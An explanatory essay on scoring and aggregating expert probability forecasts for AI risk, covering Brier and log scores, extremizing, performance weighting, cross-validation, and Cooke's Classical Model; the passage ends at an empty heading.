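# Building track records to validate methods for aggregating AI risk judgments

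## Combining forecasts and testing the combination

Forecast aggregation combines several people's forecasts of the same thing into one. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was very close to the real figure. It spread after a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and people now combine forecasts in economics, retail, energy and epidemiology, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues recount in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work. Researchers who study AI risk also need to combine forecasts, because they ask a panel how likely some disaster is, get a wide range of answers, and then have to report a single number.

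Expert estimates of AI risk vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. Discussion doesn't reliably close such gaps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Its 272 participants gave median ratings of expected harm that clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

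Suppose three specialists give 2%, 10% and 40% as the probability of some AI catastrophe this century. Their mean is 17.3% and their median is 10%. The geometric mean of their odds, an average on a logarithmic scale, gives 10.3%, and a common adjustment that pushes a combined figure away from 50% lowers that to 3.7%. The choice of method alone can therefore change the combined estimate by a factor of more than four.

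The catastrophe hasn't happened, and even if it did, a single outcome would provide very little evidence about whether 17.3% or 3.7% had been the better forecast. So the only way to judge the aggregation rules is to try them on other questions that have answers, such as whether a model passed some benchmark score by a given date or whether a certain kind of incident occurred. A question counts as resolved once somebody has recorded its outcome under criteria that the organisers fixed beforehand. A rule that does well on resolved questions may not do well on catastrophes (the problem of transfer), and no amount of scoring can entirely remove that uncertainty.

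### Scoring a forecast

For a yes/no question, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared gap between them:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not occur and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each, so 0.25 is a useful reference point when reading results.

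Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't game. The modern name for that property is propriety, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it this way: a score is proper if no forecaster can improve her expected result by stating something other than what she believes. It's easy to check with numbers. A forecaster who believes 10% and says 10% expects a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she shades her answer down to 2%, she expects 0.096. If she exaggerates to 40%, she expects 0.18. (Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, follow that convention, and readers who move between papers have to watch for it.)

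The logarithmic score is also proper. It looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

With the minus sign, lower scores are again better. A forecast of 10% scores −ln(0.90) = 0.105 if the event does not occur and −ln(0.10) = 2.303 if it does. A forecast of 0% scores infinity if the event occurs.

That difference matters a lot for AI risk, where people disagree by factors of a hundred. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.01%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, which is nearly a tie. Their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. Among the best-known forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

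Many AI questions ask for a quantity instead of a yes or no, and for those the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to the answer being x or less, and the second term switches from 0 to 1 when x reaches the true value y. In effect, the score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. An equivalent form, which is easier to calculate by hand, is the average distance between the forecast and the truth minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose somebody forecasts a year's cybercrime losses by putting a third of the probability on each of $25 billion, $30 billion and $35 billion, and the true figure is $28 billion. The score is 4.00 − 2.22 = 1.78. A forecaster who said only $30 billion would have scored 2, the absolute error,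 so the spread did slightly better than the single number.

Calibration is a different sort of thing, since it belongs to a whole set of forecasts and never to one of them. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, and compare each group's average forecast with the share of events that occurred:

Calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × (p̄ₖ − ōₖ)²

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in group k, N the total number, p̄ₖ the group's average probability and ōₖ its observed frequency. Twenty forecasts of 10% with three events give (0.10 − 0.15)² = 0.0025. That isn't evidence of much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 10% twenty times will see three or more events about a third of the time.

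Good calibration is also easy to achieve. If 10 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 10% for every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. Her Brier score is 0.09. A second forecaster says 40% on twenty questions, of which eight resolve yes, and 2.5% on the other eighty, of which two do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.0675 because he distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. Proper scores reward both calibration and the ability to make this distinction, so comparisons between aggregation methods usually use them.

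### Rules for combining

The arithmetic mean adds the forecasts and divides by their number:

Mean = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n = (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.173

When forecasts differ, their mean always gets a better Brier score than the forecasters do on average. If the event doesn't happen, the three specialists have an average Brier score of 0.057, and their mean forecast scores 0.030. If it does happen, they average 0.710, and the mean scores 0.683. The improvement is 0.027 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of forecasts by language models, discusses critics of this result and notes that an algebraic identity can't show that a more diverse crowd is more accurate. It also cites forecasting data in which wider spread went along with larger collective error. Beating the average member is therefore no evidence in favour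 of the mean, which has to beat another rule for combining forecasts.

The median is the middle forecast, here 10%. If the highest specialist forecast rose from 40% to 99%, the median would not change, but the mean would rise to 37%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites this robustness as its reason for using the median to combine experts' first-round estimates. Galton also favoured the median guess, which fell within nine pounds of the ox's weight. But Wang and colleagues find little consensus on whether the mean or the median does better. One study they review found no significant difference, another favoured the mean, and others recommended the median.

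The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, p / (1 − p). Our three forecasts become 1:49, 1:9 and 2:3. Multiply them and take the cube root:

Pooled odds = (1/49 × 1/9 × 2/3)^(1/3) = 1/8.71, or a probability of 10.3%

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, which are −3.89, −2.20 and −0.41, with a mean of −2.16. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, explains that log-odds measure the strength of evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a person's final log-odds equal her starting log-odds plus a term for what she has learned, so averaging log-odds means averaging evidence. The thesis gives the example of a monster under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and nearly ruled it out, and another has done the same for the second. Both give the third bed 49.98%, so the plain mean does too, although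 their combined evidence strongly suggests that the monster is there. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 94.6%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes, one of which must occur, and 25% to each of the other two, averaging their log-odds yields 32.5% for each outcome, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total but makes the answer about one outcome depend on which other questions were asked. The essay's other objection matters more for AI risk. Log-odds have no lower limit, so one careless extreme forecast can change the result by any amount. If the specialist with the lowest forecast said one in a million instead of 2%, the mean would fall from 17.3% to 16.7% and the median wouldn't change, but the geometric mean of odds,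 which is equivalent to averaging log-odds, would fall from 10.3% to 0.4%. A single forecast of zero would reduce it to zero.

Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the person with the tiny number knows something. One commenter on the essay imagines ten people estimating the odds that a lottery ticket will win. Nine say one in a hundred million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case in which the odd one out has looked up the answer and the other nine have guessed. Nobody can distinguish these cases by the numbers alone, which is a fair argument for settling the question by experiment.

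Extremizing goes a step further and multiplies the log-odds by a factor a greater than 1. In terms of probabilities:

Extremized p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 1.5, the average log-odds of −2.16 become −3.25, and 10.3% becomes 3.7%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this might help. The first reason is that errors near the ends of the scale have much more room in one direction than the other (a forecast that should be 99% can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low), so random error pulls the mean toward the middle. This effect doesn't apply to the median. The second reason applies to every kind of average. Sensible forecasters give less extreme probabilities because they know they lack information, but if each lacks different information, the group has less reason for caution than any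 member. If everyone shrinks their log-odds to two-thirds of what the full evidence supports, multiplying the average by 1.5 corrects for this.

How much people should extremize therefore depends on how much their evidence overlaps. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. The right combined answer is two-thirds if they saw the same flip and three-quarters if they saw separate flips. AI experts who have read the same papers and tried the same models probably share much of their evidence, so their forecasts probably need less extremizing. Baron and colleagues also report cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were too extreme.

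The formula can mislead for rare events because it pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is a sensible starting point only if yes and no were about equally likely before any evidence came in. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) treats the choice of starting point, or pivot, as separate from how far to push, and takes the example of a region where rain falls on 20% of days. A forecast of 30% there means rain is more likely than usual, so pushing it toward zero moves it in the wrong direction. The same problem arises with the three specialists. If their shared starting point was 5%, their pooled 10.3% is a sign of extra danger, and multiplying its distance from 5% (in log-odds) by 1.5 raises it to 14.5%. The same adjustment with a pivot of 50% lowers it to 3.7%, and nobody has observed the specialists' actual starting point.

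All of these rules treat the forecasters alike. Performance weighting gives larger shares to people who did better on earlier or test questions:

Weighted mean = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that sum to 1

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, distinguish customized methods like this weighting, which need past performance data, from one-size-fits-all rules like the simple average. Suppose three specialists forecast 2%, 10% and 40%, and the one at 2% has an average Brier score of 0.10 on earlier questions while the other two have 0.20 each. Weights in inverse proportion to those scores are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the weighted mean is 13.5%. If the specialist at 40% has the 0.10 score instead, the weighted mean is 23%. The same weights can also be applied to the log-odds of the forecasts.

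Weighting forecasters by their estimated errors often works no better than weighting them equally, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Bates and Granger worked out the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error, but their formula requires knowing how large everyone's errors are and how they move together. For thirty forecasters that means 465 quantities, which an analyst might have to estimate from a few dozen resolved questions. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes how the estimated weights vary so much that they are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. Wang and colleagues give a fairly recent example from M4, a large time-series forecasting competition, where a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. Most of this literature concerns single-number forecasts, though, and it may not carry over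 to probabilities of rare events.

Here is how the unweighted rules score on the three specialists, for both possible outcomes.

| Rule | Combined forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Log, no event | Log, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 0.030 | 0.683 | 0.190 | 1.753 |
| Median | 10.0% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10.3% | 0.011 | 0.805 | 0.109 | 2.273 |
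| Same, extremized by 1.5 | 3.7% | 0.001 | 0.927 | 0.038 | 3.285 |

On a single question, the rule that gave the lowest number scores best if the event doesn't happen, and the rule that gave the highest scores best if it does, so comparing the rules only becomes meaningful over many questions. Suppose many questions all draw these same three forecasts. If more than about 10.5% of them resolve yes, the mean has a better average Brier score than the extremized figure, and below that it has a worse one. Under the log score, the crossover is at about 9%. So if the true rate is 10%, the extremized forecast has the better expected Brier score and the mean has the better expected log score, however many questions there are. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Anyone who runs such a test should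 therefore pick the score before seeing the results.

### Why a rule looks better on the questions that chose it

Most of these rules have settings to adjust, such as the extremizing factor, the pivot, or the weights, and an analyst can also choose between rules. An analyst with many resolved questions will make these choices to get the best possible scores on those questions, but some of the improvement will come from luck.

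Choosing an extremizing factor from a single question shows this most clearly. Suppose the three specialists make the same forecasts as before and the event doesn't happen. A factor of 1.5 cuts the Brier score from 0.011 to 0.001. A factor of 3 lowers the forecast to 0.15% and the score to almost zero, and every larger factor scores better still. Now suppose the specialists give the same three forecasts on a second question, and this time the event happens. The factor of 3 gets a log score of 6.5, compared with 2.3 for the unadjusted forecast, where lower is better. An analyst who chose the factor from the first question would have fitted it to one outcome rather than to a general tendency among forecasters.

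The effect shrinks with more questions but persists when choosing among rules. Suppose twenty rules are equally good and chance moves each rule's average Brier score with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the luck is independent across rules, the best-scoring rule will look about 0.019 better than it is. Real rules scored on the same questions share much of their luck, so the overstatement will normally be smaller, but differences between good methods can be small too. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that when two combinations use the same underlying forecasts, noise in those forecasts can easily obscure the effect of their different weights.

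The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which scores a rule on questions that were not used to choose or fit it. When questions are scarce, cross-validation gets more use out of them. The analyst splits the archive into, say, ten parts, fits the rule on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Rules with fewer adjustable parameters are also less prone to overfitting, which is partly why *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) recommends its single-parameter log-odds rule.

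Even with cross-validation, the test data can influence the choice of the rule being tested. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) compares several pooling rules over ten folds, using data from the mortgage company Fannie Mae and the used-car seller Carvana, and its own rule performs best on average in both. But that rule has an adjustable parameter, and the value in each comparison (40 in one, 9 in the other) is the one with the lowest average loss on the held-out data, which was also used to compare the rules. With one parameter, the benefit is probably slight. It would be cleaner to choose the parameter using only the fitting data in each split and look at the test data afterwards.

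### Ways to split the questions

The simplest way to split the questions is to assign them at random, some for fitting the rule and some for testing it. This guards against a rule that has only adapted to the quirks of particular questions. It works well if the questions are roughly independent, but AI questions often aren't. An archive might include questions on whether any model will pass 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the same benchmark by the same date, and a single release could settle all four. If those four are split at random, the fitting set will probably contain a near-copy of a test question. The rule then gets credit for predicting an outcome that was, in effect, already in the data used to fit it.

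A split by time means fitting the rule on earlier questions and testing it on later ones. It protects against using later information to fit the rule, and it resembles actual use, since anyone combining forecasts today has only past results to go on. It also exposes rules that worked in one period but not the next, for instance because the forecasters became less timid. A question should be used for fitting only if it resolved before people made the test forecasts. Otherwise, a weight supposedly available in March could depend on a June outcome.

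Douven's study shows why a time split matters. He asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Their latest training cutoff was August 2025, so a model could have read the answers to questions that resolved earlier. Douven fitted his learned rules on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested every rule on 94 that resolved later. On his initial set of 208 questions, which mixes early and late ones, the average of five small models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the average of ten commercial models. On the 94 later questions the gap was 8.9%, which suggests that much of the commercial models' apparent skill came from remembering answers in their training data.

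Among the rules that need no fitting, the plain mean did best on the later questions, with a Brier score of 0.313 against 0.343 for the median, and the geometric mean of odds did worse than both. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Douven also reduced a version of the network to a formula that uses only two of the models, and this scored 0.243 on the same 94 questions. He had retrained that version to understand what the network had learned, not to test it, and the 208 questions he used include 48 of the 94, so the formula's score should be discounted.

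A split by group holds back every question about one benchmark, one company or one kind of incident, and fits the rule on everything else. This keeps near-copies of a question from appearing in both the fitting and test sets. It is also the closest test to the real problem, because nobody will ever have weights fitted on earlier AI catastrophes. If weights learned from benchmark questions don't improve forecasts about cyber incidents, there is little reason to trust them on human extinction. The result is noisier, though, because two hundred questions may form only eight or ten groups, and one odd group can then decide the outcome. Where the archive is large enough, the strictest test splits by both time and group, using only later questions from groups that were not used to fit the rule.

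### Baselines

A score means little without something to compare it with, and the comparison should include methods that involve no expertise at all.

The crudest forecast is no change, which assumes that whatever is true today will still be true on the closing date. For a quantity, that means repeating the latest value. For a yes/no question, it usually means predicting, for example, that a law won't pass or a record won't be broken. Giving such an event a probability of about 2% instead of zero avoids an infinite log score if it does happen. Trend extrapolation assumes that things will keep changing as they have been.

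The cybercrime question in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026, shows how much simple baselines can differ. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If losses stay at that level, they will be $21 billion in 2031. If they keep rising by about $3.6 billion a year, they will reach $42 billion, and if they keep growing by about 27% a year, they will reach $87 billion. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Both figures lie between the two growth trends, either of which is a reasonable baseline, so whoever runs the test has to say in advance which trend counts. Otherwise it would be very tempting to choose the one that is easier to beat.

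The historical frequency is a suitable baseline for repeated events. If 20% of similar past questions resolved yes, the baseline forecast is 20% for every new question, and its expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 as long as the frequency holds. The frequency must be calculated from the fitting data, because calculating it from the test data would use the outcomes being forecast. This baseline is hard to beat for rare events. If an event happens in 1% of cases, always forecasting 1% gives an average Brier score of 0.0099, and always forecasting 0% gives 0.0100. Both are far better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, and they are nearly identical even though a 0% forecast means the event is impossible. The log score distinguishes the two as soon as the event happens once, because it gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty.

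Baselines can also change how we interpret a published contest. In Douven's test, the plain mean beat the median and the geometric mean of odds, but its score of 0.313 was clearly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could have gotten by answering 50% to all 94 questions. The neural network, at 0.264, was also worse than this baseline. The two-model formula beat the baseline with 0.243, but it had prior exposure to about half of the questions. Among the rules without such exposure, only the logistic regression beat the baseline, scoring 0.241, an improvement of less than 4%.

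## Cooke's archive of expert studies

In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to check expert opinion against data before anyone relies on it. His method, the Classical Model, puts two kinds of question to a panel. Some are the client's own questions, which nobody can settle by measurement. The others are calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. An expert who does well on the calibration questions gets more weight in the panel's combined answer to the client. (The word "classical" refers to classical hypothesis testing, which supplies the score.)

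Each study of this kind produces expert judgments on questions with known answers, so researchers can reuse the studies to compare aggregation methods. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) released the first 45 panels, in which 521 experts made about 67,000 judgments on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes, water pollution and bank risk. By 2020, the archive had grown to include 49 panels held since 2006, which follow a more uniform design and cover 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. These newer panels resemble AI risk panels in that a handful of domain experts estimate things that nobody can measure in time for the decision.

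A good calibration question asks for something an expert can reason about but can't recall. For example, a panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). General-knowledge questions don't work. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that experts do no better on them than other people, and that their results don't predict how well they will do in their own field. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) rates questions by subject and timing. The best ones come from exactly the client's subject and concern a figure that will appear shortly after the panel meets. Past figures from a neighbouring subject are a last resort. Most studies use about ten questions, though Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15.

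### From percentiles to weights

For every question, each expert gives three values: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, to which she has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her percentiles are right, the true answers to many questions should fall into the bins in roughly those proportions. The calibration score measures how well they do:

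R = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here M is the number of calibration questions, pₖ is the probability of bin k, and sₖ is the share of true answers that fell into it. An empty bin adds nothing to R. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, R roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability that this distribution gives a value at least as large as R. The score is a p-value, where higher is better, and is different from the calibration error described earlier.

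Suppose an expert answers ten questions and the truth falls into her four bins 0, 5, 4 and 1 times. Then R = 20 × (0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)) = 1.50, and her calibration score is 0.68. Another expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six answers fall outside his 90% ranges when he should have expected one. His R is 15.0 and his score is about 0.002. Nobody can score 1 on ten questions, because that would require counts of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. The best possible counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, which score 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into gaps between high scores, partly because the chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions.

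An expert could get a decent calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also has an information score:

Information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

The new term, rₖ, is the share of the question's range that bin k covers. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value any expert gave, extended to include the true answer if necessary, plus a margin of 10% at each end. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale. The score depends only on how concentrated the expert's answers are, so an expert can raise it just by moving her percentiles closer together.

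An expert's combined score is the product of the two scores, and each expert's weight is proportional to it. The table compares three imaginary experts who each answered ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100, with a similar spread every time.

| Expert | Bin counts | Typical percentiles | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 30, 50, 70 | 0.683 | 0.551 | 0.376 | 87% |
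| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 40, 50, 60 | 0.002 | 1.146 | 0.002 | 0% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10, 35, 90 | 0.550 | 0.105 | 0.058 | 13% |

Expert B has twice the information score of expert A, but his calibration score is hundreds of times lower. In real panels, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three and calibration scores by several orders of magnitude, so calibration determines most of the weights.

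B's weight is exactly zero because the model gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. Some cut-off is necessary to make the score proper in the long run, so that experts do best by stating what they believe, but the theory doesn't determine where to put it. Analysts usually try each expert's score as the cut-off and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information on the calibration questions. This clearly fits the rule to the same questions later used to grade it. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits the idea of choosing the cut-off this way to Simon French and adds that another practitioner, Willy Aspinall, prefers a cut-off low enough to leave everyone with some weight.

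Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can produce a narrow range that all the experts consider unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability across both experts' ranges.

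Colson and Cooke describe how this worked in a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water costs in 2006, before the official figures came out. The best calibration score was 0.45, and the worst was around two in a billion. The lowest-scoring expert also gave the most concentrated answers to the client's questions. Two experts received all the weight, split 65% to 35%, and their combination scored 0.93 on calibration, compared with 0.04 for equal weighting. Both weightings gave nearly the same median estimates of the damage, but the 90% ranges were 34% wider on average under equal weighting.

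### Scores on the questions that set the weights

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) analysed 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Individually, the experts did badly. A well-calibrated expert would score below 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics, by chance only about one time in twenty. Only 87 of the 320 experts scored above it, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

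Equal weighting corrects most of this miscalibration. Its lowest calibration score in any of the 33 studies was 0.04, because averaging the distributions of experts who are overconfident in different places produces a fairly wide distribution. Averaging their percentiles instead loses that benefit, and it scored below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies. The baseline for performance weighting is therefore a method that is already well calibrated, even though most of the individual experts aren't.

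On the questions used to set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and its combined score was 3.4 times as high on average (geometric mean). The exception was a four-person panel called Nebraska. When the weights varied from question to question according to how concentrated each expert's answer was, performance weighting won in 31 studies. But these comparisons favor performance weighting because its weights and cut-off were fitted to the same questions used to test it, while equal weighting has nothing to fit.

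### The dispute over how to split the questions

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well the method performs out of sample. The ideal test would use the client's questions, but those rarely get answers, so he used the calibration questions. He removed one question, recalculated the weights from the rest, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for every question. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, but it would win at least that many by chance about a fifth of the time.

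Cooke replied by splitting the questions differently. In the 13 usable studies with at least 16 calibration questions, he set the weights on one half of the questions, tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. He counted 20 wins for performance weighting in 26 runs and put the probability of that happening by chance at 0.0012. That figure is the probability of 21 or more wins; the probability of 20 or more is 0.0047. On calibration alone, performance weighting won 13 runs, lost 7 and tied 6. The result still favours his method, but less decisively than he reported.

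Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, returned to removing one question at a time and applied the test to 40 studies. They found no significant difference between performance weighting and equal weighting, although their earlier paper, on 28 studies, had found performance weighting significantly better. Both methods beat the best single expert, but Lin and Cheng questioned whether calibration questions were worth the effort of writing them. Colson and Cooke object that some of Lin and Cheng's scores don't match those in the original studies.

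Cooke's main objection was to the test itself. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) illustrates the objection with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. Ten tosses come up five heads and five tails, so the experts have done equally well and get equal weights, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining tosses favour, by a factor of four, the expert who expected heads, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 68%. The test then scores this forecast on the missing tail, to which it gave a chance of only 32%. Removing a head causes the opposite error. Over all ten tosses, the weighted forecast looks about a hundred times worse than it should.

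The same thing happens with real panels, because removing a question helps whoever got it wrong. In a European study of how pollution disperses, one expert's weight ranged from 40% to 100% depending on which of the 23 questions was removed. The objection is sound, so the leave-one-out results understate how well performance weighting does, though they don't show by how much. Cooke recognised that his own half-and-half split had a problem too. An expert who did unusually well on one half of a fixed set must have done worse on the other half, which tends to give each method one win per study.

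In a 2014 paper, Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues avoided choosing a single split by testing every possible division of the calibration questions in 62 studies. A study with ten questions has 1,022 such divisions. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 45 of the studies, and on average its score was more than twice as high. Its median was also closer to the truth in 74% of some 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few hundred experts and questions, so the number of studies is a better guide to how much evidence there is. Eggstaff's team had also cut the largest studies into pieces, and reviewers of the code later found some minor errors.

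Colson and Cooke ran the corrected code on the 33 newer studies. This table gives their results by the share of questions used to set weights.

| Share used to set weights | Studies won by performance weighting | Average ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 of 33 | 1.53 |

The standard was to base the weights on 80% of the questions, because weights based on fewer questions vary too much and don't resemble those a client would receive. In 2013, Cooke had instead recommended using less than half of the questions for the weights and keeping at least eight for the test. If there were no difference between the methods, 26 or more wins would happen about once in a thousand tries. The best predictor of success was the quality of the best expert on the panel. The number of experts and the number of questions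 made no noticeable difference.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, International Journal of Forecasting) is the latest large update. With the 80% split, performance weighting won in 42 of 49 studies, and its combined score was 1.63 times as high on average.

### What the wins consist of

The update also reports calibration and information, the two parts of the combined score, separately. Out of sample, equal weighting had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weighting. Performance weighting had the better combined score because its distributions were much more concentrated. Cooke and colleagues regard the loss of calibration as modest and outweighed by the gain in information. They note that doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% ranges.

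On such small tests, this trade can reward overconfidence. With ten calibration questions, an 80% split leaves only two for testing. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster halves all her ranges, her 90% ranges will contain the truth only about 60% of the time, assuming her errors follow a bell curve. On a two-question test, her average calibration score falls from about 0.56 to 0.33, a factor of 1.7, while her information score can double. Her combined score therefore goes up, although her forecasts are worse. On a ten-question test, the same change would reduce her average calibration score by a factor of more than three (from 0.44 to 0.13 in Cooke's own simulations), and her combined score would fall. The high win rate at the 80% split may therefore be partly due to overconfidence that a two-question test penalizes too little.

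The published averages allow a rough estimate of overconfidence. With two test questions, a calibration score of 0.43 is about what to expect from someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth 75% of the time, and 0.54 from someone whose ranges contain it close to 90% of the time. These percentages are only approximate because a few studies had three test questions and others had one. Someone choosing a safety margin might well prefer the wider ranges. The 50% split is less affected by the problem because it usually leaves five questions for testing. Performance weighting still did better in 22 of 33 studies under that split, but its advantage was much smaller, at 1.28. That seems a fairer estimate than 3.4 or even 1.63.

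Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differ in skill. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each made-up expert a random mixture of everybody's answers, and compared the shuffled panels with the real one. If the differences between experts were noise, the real panel's average calibration score should be above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was above that level in 20. So some experts are reliably better than others within a session, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that the differences could be noise in about a fifth of the studies.

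The paper also treats this as evidence against equal weighting, on the grounds that equal weights could only be as good if the experts didn't differ. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ a great deal even when ten questions are too few to measure by how much. This is the forecast combination puzzle again. A 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, shows how unstable the weights can be. Across its 560 possible training sets, eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the general method but can't validate the weights in any one study.

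When a client wants only a single best estimate, averaging the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result works better than averaging their medians, even without performance weights. Over 570 predictions, the average of the medians was 1.46 times as far from the truth (again a geometric mean). In the salmonella question, the average of the medians was 533, while the median of the averaged distribution was close to the correct 200. Adding performance weights raised the factor to 1.65, but those weights came from the same questions.

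Part of the disagreement is about what a good score is. Cooke rejects the Brier score, using the example of two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second uses the same probabilities equally often, but it never rains when she says less than 50% and always rains when she says more. Her Brier score is 0.083 and his is 0.168. Lower is better, so she beats him even though her probabilities are wrong, which Cooke considers a serious flaw. But anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella would rather listen to her, and an analyst could easily correct her probabilities afterwards. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025), which Cooke co-authored, has since applied five accuracy measures, including the CRPS, to 6,864 estimates from the 49 studies and found that the measures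 behave differently. So a method that wins on Cooke's combined score may not win on the scores that forecasting tournaments use.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) extends Cooke's method to language models, treating them as the experts and weighting their answers by Cooke's scores. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. They helped most when a model was reliable on some subjects but not others.

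### Calibration questions for AI risk

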